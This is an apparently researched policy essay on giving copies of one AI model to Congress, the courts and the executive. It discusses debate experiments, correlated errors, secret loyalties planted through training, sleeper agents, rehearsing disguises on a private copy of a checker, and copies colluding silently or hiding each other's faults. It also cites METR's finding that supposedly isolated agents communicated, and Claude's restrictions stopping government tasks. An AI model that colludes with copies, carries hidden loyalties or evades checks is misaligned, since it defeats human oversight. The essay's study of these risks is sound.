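*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many language models used as evaluators appear to favour their own answers because they cannot tell which answer is right. Controlling for this reduced the bias on a set of maths problems by almost 99% on average, though a clear preference remained on a test of general knowledge. This eases the worry that copies will be loyal to one another, but Congress's instance could still approve a bad legal argument because it would have made the same argument. The abuse would then go through even if the instance had no bias.

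People may be at a disadvantage too. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges tended to prefer AI-written medical answers to human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. Such a preference does not mean that the AI's work is better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of six recent models, tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. If a committee asks its instance to compare the agency's polished report on the frozen accounts with an employee's clumsy complaint, the instance may favor the agency's report for its style, even if the complaint is accurate.

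### Whether copies can take opposite sides

Even if the court's instance sees the abuse, it still has to report it, which means exposing a copy of itself. The best evidence that copies can oppose each other comes from debate experiments. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) that two copies of one system argue for different answers before a judge, with a reward only for the winner. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw in an argument would recognise it once the opponent pointed it out.

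In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. When weaker AI models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, so persuasiveness helped the copy with the right answer more than the copy with the wrong one.

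A later study from Google DeepMind, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), was less encouraging. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had been told at random which side to argue. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had read something the judge had not. Results on other tasks, such as maths problems, were mixed. Congress and the courts are usually in the situation where debate helped, because the executive's files contain facts they have not seen. They would still need an equivalent of those verified quotations, because debate would be much less useful if only one side could open the records.

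These experiments show that copies will argue against each other when told to, and that their arguments are good enough to help a judge. The experiments did not measure whether either copy held anything back. The stakes were also trivial, since no copy risked being retrained or shut down if its opponent exposed it. A debate also cannot reveal a flaw that neither copy notices. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knew it contained an error but could not find it.

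Lawyers face a similar problem, and their rules require more than the ability to argue well. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not represent two clients who are suing each other in the same case, even if both agree. The ban generally extends to everyone else in the lawyer's firm. A lawyer who represented both clients might go easy on one or use one client's secrets to help the other, and neither client could easily tell.

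Opposing sides can share a good deal. English barristers in the same set of chambers often appear against each other. They may share a building, clerks and a reputation, but they are self-employed and keep their own fees and files. Not everyone is comfortable with barristers sharing chambers with others in a case, and in 2008 an international arbitration tribunal barred a barrister because the tribunal's president belonged to the same chambers.

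Instances with separate memories, computers and budgets would be more like barristers in chambers, while instances that a single official or supplier could instruct would be more like members of one firm. But both comparisons overstate the instances' independence, because even partners in a law firm have different minds. The executive could exploit the instances' similarity in a way no law firm could, even if every instance were perfectly loyal. Suppose the president orders the executive's instance to disguise the ten illegal seizures. If Congress's instance has the same weights, the executive can run a private copy, give it Congress's likely instructions and show it different versions of the files until it finds nothing wrong.

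This changes what the formula means, because a correlation measured on ordinary mistakes shows how often two checkers happen to fail together, whereas someone hiding an abuse deliberately chooses a case the checker will fail on. Congress's instance could try to guess where it would have hidden the seizures itself. But it has the harder task, because the executive can see in rehearsal when a disguise works, while Congress cannot see what it has missed. The rehearsal would be much less reliable if Congress used separately trained weights and kept them secret.

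Identical weights could also let disloyal copies cooperate without sending messages. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* expects that AI agents may soon reason almost perfectly about what their copies are thinking. If each copy can work out that the other would conceal a fault, both can conceal it without agreeing to. LawAI suggests that courts may need rules for when several instances count as one actor. If they did, the lawyers' rule would apply, and the same model could not serve both the agency and the committee investigating it.

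Even ordinary communication between instances is hard to prevent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together. Separate memories and computers protect a branch only if they keep the instances isolated. They would not remove a hidden loyalty that a developer had trained into every copy.

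### Whether human officials are any more independent

Human officials are not independent of one another either. In 2025, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices had studied law at Harvard or Yale. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own. Members of a party often excuse the same scandals. If Madison's checks have survived these ties among people, perhaps they could also survive instances that resemble each other.

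Judging by the available numbers, people seem to be less alike than AI models. In Knight and Leveson's study of human-written programs, 54 of the 90 pairs that combined one faulty program from each university never failed on the same test. The correlation calculated from their results averaged only about 0.04 across the pairs. The most similar pair reached 0.59, roughly the correlation between an ordinary pair of small AI models in the study of numerical estimates. This comparison is only a hint, because rare software faults and errors in estimates may not behave the same way. Kim and colleagues cite a more direct comparison on creative tasks, in which AI models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

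Party loyalty is a better objection, because it can make officials fail together on exactly the abuses that matter. If the president's party controls Congress, the correlation between what the White House ignores and what the committee chairs ignore may be close to 1. But members of the opposition look hardest where the president's supporters look away, which makes the correlation negative. If each checker misses 5% of abuses (*p*) and the correlation between their misses (*r*) is −0.05, both would miss only about one abuse in 10,000, fewer than if they were independent. Madison's wish for ambition to counteract ambition can be read as a wish for this negative correlation.

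Instances could take on some of that rivalry from their principals. If the opposition can order its own searches, it will have its instance examine files that the majority would rather leave closed. This should reduce the number of problems missed because no one looked. It will not help when both instances misread the same file in the same way, and elections do not replace half of the instances with systems that think differently.

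Differences between people also matter when someone has to refuse an order. The officers in South Korea had the same training and the same president but reacted differently. If one copy of a model accepts a cover story about a counter-terrorism drill, every other copy that gets the same briefing will probably accept it too. If 20 copies replaced the 20 people who must obey in the example plot, the plotters would be closer to needing one person's obedience than 20 people's.

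### Tests for much stronger systems

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions with known answers. Researchers may not know the right answers to the questions a superintelligence handles, but they can still measure shared mistakes by planting abuses themselves. They could create mock agency records, hide illegal decisions in them and have pairs of checkers search for those decisions. Some pairs would be copies of the same system, some would be different systems from one supplier, and some would be systems from different suppliers.

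The test would have to be large. If each checker misses 5% of 10,000 planted abuses, both will miss the same abuse about 168 times if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, and about 310 times if the correlation is 0.6. Those results are easy to tell apart. With only 200 planted abuses, the figures would be about three and six, and chance could easily produce either. Testing better checkers would take even more cases because they would miss fewer. Researchers would probably want AI to write the cases, but a model might design only abuses that it could recognise itself. They should therefore include real scandals that auditors or reporters uncovered, and keep those cases out of the models' training data.

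They should then let an opponent choose the hiding places. In half the trials, the executive's instance could practise on a private copy of the checker. If practice makes concealment much more successful when the two models have identical weights but not when their weights differ, Congress has a strong reason to pay for its own model. If practice makes little difference, giving Congress a copy of the executive's model would be less dangerous than it looks.

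Testing whether instances are loyal to one another requires a different experiment. Researchers could give an instance a flawed report and ask it to list every fault for its principal, saying in some trials that a copy of itself wrote the report and in others that a competitor's model did. They could add that the author would be retrained if the faults came to light. Because the report is the same in every trial, listing fewer faults when the author is said to be a copy would be evidence of favouritism. To test for silent cooperation, researchers could show two instances that cannot communicate a fault that stays hidden only if neither reports it. It would be a serious warning if pairs of copies hid the fault more often than pairs of unrelated models.

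A bad result in these loyalty tests would be more informative than a good one, because a superintelligence that recognised the test could report its copy's faults just to pass. The measurements of shared mistakes are less vulnerable to this problem, provided the checkers are trying to find the abuses. If pairs from different suppliers had a correlation of about 0.2 on the hardest planted cases, the second branch's instance would be 80% as effective as an independent one, and using separate models would help a great deal. If the correlation kept rising with ability, as it did among the models that Goel and colleagues studied, the branches would pay for several systems but get little more than one opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again whenever a model is updated, since two models that fail on different cases this year may share training data or a base model next year.

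## Who controls what all the instances have in common

A model update can change what every branch's instance does, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. Under shared rules, the same update reaches every branch because one system serves them all. Separate command has the same weakness, though less obviously. Each branch's instance can have its own orders and memory, but the instances may still have a shared layer of weights, training, updates, computing hardware and supplier. Whoever controls that layer can influence all three branches without giving an order to any of them.

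Madison thought Virginia's legislature had indirect influence over judges because they depended on it for their pay. A judge notices a pay cut, but may not notice that the system's case memos have begun to favor the police slightly more.

### Training and updates

A hostile controller could influence several branches with one small change. Suppose the agency that freezes bank accounts has an ally at the supplier, who only has to make the next model slightly more likely to describe ninety-day freezes as routine. The committee's briefings would become less alarming, and the judge's memos would present the agency's legal theory as more convincing. Nobody would have given an illegal order, so the logs would not contain one.

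The extreme case is what Forethought's report on coups calls a secret loyalty, in which an AI system seems to serve the public while it advances the interests of a small group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how it could spread. The head of an AI company tells its mostly AI staff to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation helps design the next and passes the loyalty on, until governments and armies are using models that have it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

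The three think company leaders are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty, though officials or foreign spies could also do it. The executive is the branch best placed to take control of training. It is the largest customer, it runs the intelligence agencies, and it can threaten to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Congress would have to set training requirements openly, by passing a law, and courts have to wait for someone to sue.

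A model's weights can stay the same between updates. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that the AI company Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before using. A branch of government in the same position would know to look for tampering whenever it received a replacement.

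### How a branch could check its own instance

The easiest check is to confirm that the right model is running. Software can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. If each branch recorded the fingerprint of the model it had approved, it could detect a later substitution, but not a loyalty already in the approved model.

Testers could then look for bias by showing the instance the same file twice, once with a supporter of the president as the suspect and once with an opponent, and comparing its advice. Thousands of these pairs would probably reveal a general bias, but not a loyalty that stays hidden until the instance receives a signal. If the signal is a phrase of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible phrases. A billion tests would try only one in a million billion of them.

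Forethought also recommends examining the training data and training code, where someone may have left traces. The company's security would have to protect against its own senior executives, since they are among the suspects. Even then, outside auditors may struggle if the company's technology is far ahead of theirs. They would probably need AI to read so much data, and an AI from the same company might have the same loyalty.

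Ideally, a branch would look inside the model and see whom it served. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, can't yet do this reliably, and they have no complete account of how a large model works. Congress could use their tools to find warning signs, but finding none would not prove that its instance was loyal.

Somebody also has to interpret the results for Congress. O'Keefe thinks it would be unwise to rely on executive bodies for this, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, or USAi, the executive's own AI platform. This is one reason he proposes a congressional AI office.

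### Computing hardware

Someone who controls the computers may not need the supplier's help. They could load different weights, add hidden instructions to a branch's questions, or turn the machines off. The supplier may keep little control. In the Anthropic case, the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of the model existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked the model.

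The executive is again best placed to take control, because it commands the soldiers and police who could occupy a data centre. A president could say they were there to prevent sabotage, and in an emergency that might be true. Congress and the courts could buy their own machines, but they have no comparable force to defend them.

*Law-Following AI* mentions technical mechanisms that would keep AI henchmen, agents that break the law for their principals, off large-scale computing infrastructure. This could stop a disloyal system from getting the computing power it needed, but somebody would have to decide which systems counted as henchmen. If an executive agency decided, it could shut down Congress's instance during an investigation by withdrawing the instance's certificate.

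### How the executive used its power over a supplier

A supplier can withdraw its product or limit what the product will do, and a powerful customer can threaten the supplier. Both dangers appeared in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its model Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to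 it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The company sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked all these measures.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and now said that the company might "poison" a future update. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could do the same and found no articulable reason to expect it of Anthropic. The law Hegseth had used covers sabotage by "an adversary", and openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished the company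 for criticising it.

A month later, on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). This case arose under a different law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. They pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions.

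On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The September ruling stands for now. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

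The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a general might discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it. It could have addressed this by choosing another product, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The ban on dealing with Anthropic went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. The law Hegseth used required the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Congress needed this information to restrain the executive and had a right to it, but Hegseth left it out of the six identical letters he sent to committees, and the committees did not ask for it.

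### Whether Congress and the courts could keep using Claude

Trump's order applied to federal agencies, so Congress and the courts remained legally free to use Claude, but they lost a discounted offer that the executive had arranged. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, arranged for all three branches to have Claude for a nominal $1 (GSA, 2025). Congress and the judiciary only had to approve it for their own use. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency ended the deal for all three branches on the day of Trump's order.

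The interruption was short, because GSA restored the earlier arrangements after Lin's order in March. In August a congressional aide was using Claude to run an office's communications budget, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The September ruling covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, so it doesn't stop Congress or the courts from using Claude. FedScoop reported that the discounted deal was due to end on 31 October anyway. A branch that wanted to be sure of keeping a product would have to sign and pay for its own contract.

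Neither chamber of Congress publishes its list of approved AI tools, so outsiders rely on leaked memos and reporters. The courts' policies are similarly hard to find. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* names the three tools approved for the Senate. House staff are allowed to use the same three and Claude, according to RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff* (2026). FedScoop also reports that millions of executive branch employees have used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the purchasing agency's deals. ChatGPT and Gemini are in use or approved in both chambers and the executive, so a hidden flaw in either could affect both the officials who carry out a policy and the legislators who investigate it.

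The House also considered using the executive's USAi platform, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). That would have given the executive control of the supplier, the contract and access.

In *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026) argues that Congress should set the rules for advanced AI, because neither the White House nor technology companies should decide such a large question alone. Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the argument would limit the company too, because a supplier's contract would matter much less if Congress decided whether the military may use autonomous weapons.

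### Who decides what the law means for the servant

Even if nobody tampers with the superintelligence, it has to interpret the law, and all its instances might interpret it the same way. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether an agent should rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide.

Judges disagree about whether to give more weight to a law's wording, its purpose or its history. Greater intelligence would not settle that disagreement, so training would settle it for a superintelligence, even one that read statutes better than most judges do. A developer that rewarded the model for following the exact wording would in effect be choosing a judicial philosophy for the whole government. Presidents can only try to do this by nominating judges one at a time, and the Senate has to confirm each one.

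If the servant follows its predictions of how courts would rule, human judges remain in charge, but each appointment would matter sooner. If a new justice changed the likely outcome of a case, the servant could change its conduct across the country before anyone had brought that case. Courts could also lose the chance to correct a wrong prediction. If the servant wrongly expected a court to forbid an action, it would never take that action, so nobody would sue and no court would rule that the action was legal.

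The prediction would be least useful if the judges relied on the same model. The servant would predict a ruling, and another instance would then draft that ruling for the judges. The prediction would nearly always be right, but this would show only that the two instances agreed.

Some rules never reach a court. For example, federal taxpayers usually can't sue just because the government spends money illegally, and judges avoid most disputes about whether a president may go to war. An agent that asked only whether a court would stop it could ignore these rules. It would do better to ask what a court would decide if it had to hear the case, although there would be few precedents. Congress has its own auditors, who already issue opinions on illegal spending, but it might not be able to make the agent obey them, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom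 Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

If no court has ruled on what a law means, the president's interpretation usually prevails within the executive branch. Under an executive order of February 2025, the president and the attorney general provide authoritative interpretations of the law for the branch. An employee who thinks an interpretation is wrong can still complain, delay or resign, but a superintelligence bound by that interpretation would apply it throughout the branch at once.

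Supporters of presidential control can argue that somebody must settle disagreements between agencies, and that voters can at least blame the president for a bad reading of the law. If the servant preferred its own reading, its developer might have more influence than the president. These are good reasons to let the president decide how an agency calculates a benefit when the statute is unclear, but much weaker reasons to let the president decide how far presidential power extends. A reasonable compromise would make the president's published readings binding on ordinary questions that no court has decided, but not on the limits of presidential power. The president's lawyers would argue that most questions were ordinary, so a court would need the power to decide which were.

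A single trial judge could also have too much influence. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue orders protecting people across the country who are not part of the case. A servant that predicts rulings could restore much of the effect of such orders. An order protecting only the baker who sued could change how the servant predicts other courts will rule, and therefore how it treats everyone else.

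*Law-Following AI* suggests having a randomly drawn panel of trial judges decide such disputes, which would reduce this risk. If 10% of judges held an unusual view, someone who wanted it applied nationally and could choose where to sue could find a judge who agreed. In a random panel of three, at least two would agree only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If 40% of judges held the view, they would form a majority on about 35% of panels, so random panels are good at excluding eccentric opinions but not at settling real disagreements. A judge could still protect the baker immediately while the panel considered whether to protect everyone else.

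The executive is best placed to seize control of interpretation because its lawyers can tell every agency what a law means on the day it takes effect. The courts can overrule those lawyers, but only when a suitable case reaches them. Congress can rewrite the law, but it may need enough votes to overcome a veto.

### Congressional approval before deployment

O'Keefe's plan would ban AI by default from the executive's most easily abused functions, such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments, until Congress passed a law for each exception. Agencies could still use narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials, and they would have generous funding to build and test prototypes of other systems. Agencies would brief the relevant committees during development, before the president submitted a formal proposal, and Congress could negotiate changes before it voted.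 Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system and suppliers who knowingly helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

Congress would act by passing laws, as the Supreme Court required in *Chadha*. The penalties for suppliers would give a company a good reason to refuse an illegal order from its largest customer.

By contrast, several Senate bills introduced in May and June 2026 would set general standards for military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes one that would require systems used in applying force to make no more errors than trained human operators. Setting such standards would take less of Congress's time than approving each system. But most of the bills are vague about what a successful test should show, which may leave the Pentagon to judge its own systems.

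The hardest part of O'Keefe's plan may be deciding what counts as a new system. The plan would let Congress allow maintenance and security fixes in advance while forbidding riskier uses. That distinction works for ordinary software, but if updating a model means replacing all its weights, the same file could contain both a routine improvement and a new loyalty. Congress would then have to pass a law for every update or treat each replacement as maintenance, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

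O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might hold up useful technology, but replies that the first Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. Deadlock over a new system is tolerable because people keep doing the work. Deadlock is more dangerous when an approval expires several years later, because the agency may no longer have people who can do the work. Congress would then have to choose between a system it distrusts and no service at all.

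The plan also covers only the executive. A compromised update could still reach Congress and the courts through their own contracts.

### Several suppliers

If each branch bought its model from a different company, a secret loyalty in one company's model would not affect all three branches. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that every branch is compromised is 5% with a single supplier and one in 8,000 (0.05³) with three independent suppliers, although correlated failures would make the real figure higher.

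But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). This matters if one bad system can do serious damage alone, as a system that runs the army could. A second supplier for Congress would help expose that damage but might not stop it.

Having more suppliers does not necessarily protect each one from the executive. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. Competition made Anthropic easier to punish because the Pentagon could replace it. Several suppliers would protect the other branches better if Congress and the courts signed separate contracts and a law stopped the executive from penalising a company for serving them. The branches would then have to pay for three sets of security checks, and their systems might not work well together.

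### Updates that need every branch's consent

The branches could also control the shared layer jointly. Each would hold a secret digital key, and the servant's computers would load new weights only if all three branches had signed them. Changes to the rules that rank the branches' orders could also require all three signatures. Forethought proposes similar shared control for any single government-led AI project, with several parties on its governing board and mandatory outside audits.

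Under separate command, each branch can refuse an update to its own instance. Joint consent matters most under shared rules, where one update affects every branch. Requiring it would probably take a constitutional amendment, because a statute that let one chamber block changes to a system that executes the law would conflict with *Chadha*, and approving software updates falls outside the federal courts' normal role of deciding disputes.

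The table shows the downside of requiring everyone's consent if each branch blocks or delays a good repair 10% of the time, accepts a harmful update 10% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Good repairs accepted promptly | Harmful updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The executive alone | 90% | 10% |
| Any two branches | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three branches | 72.9% | 0.1% |

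Requiring all three branches to approve an update blocks nearly every harmful one but delays more than a quarter of the good repairs. A delay of a few weeks would be acceptable for most improvements, but not for an urgent repair. Suppose attackers discover a sentence that makes the superintelligence release money from any account, and the supplier has a repaired model ready by morning. The executive signs at once, the courts' experts want three days to test it, and the Senate majority leader asks for a budget concession first. Returning to the previous version would not help if it has the same flaw.

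The rules could let any branch immediately stop the servant from making payments, but that would also stop pension payments. A better emergency rule might let two branches install a repair that would expire after seven days unless the third agreed. They would have to give the third branch a copy at once, and the repair could not change that branch's access to the servant or the ranking of its orders. Seven days is still long enough for a secretly loyal model to do great harm. If one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, requiring two branches to agree might offer little more protection than requiring one.
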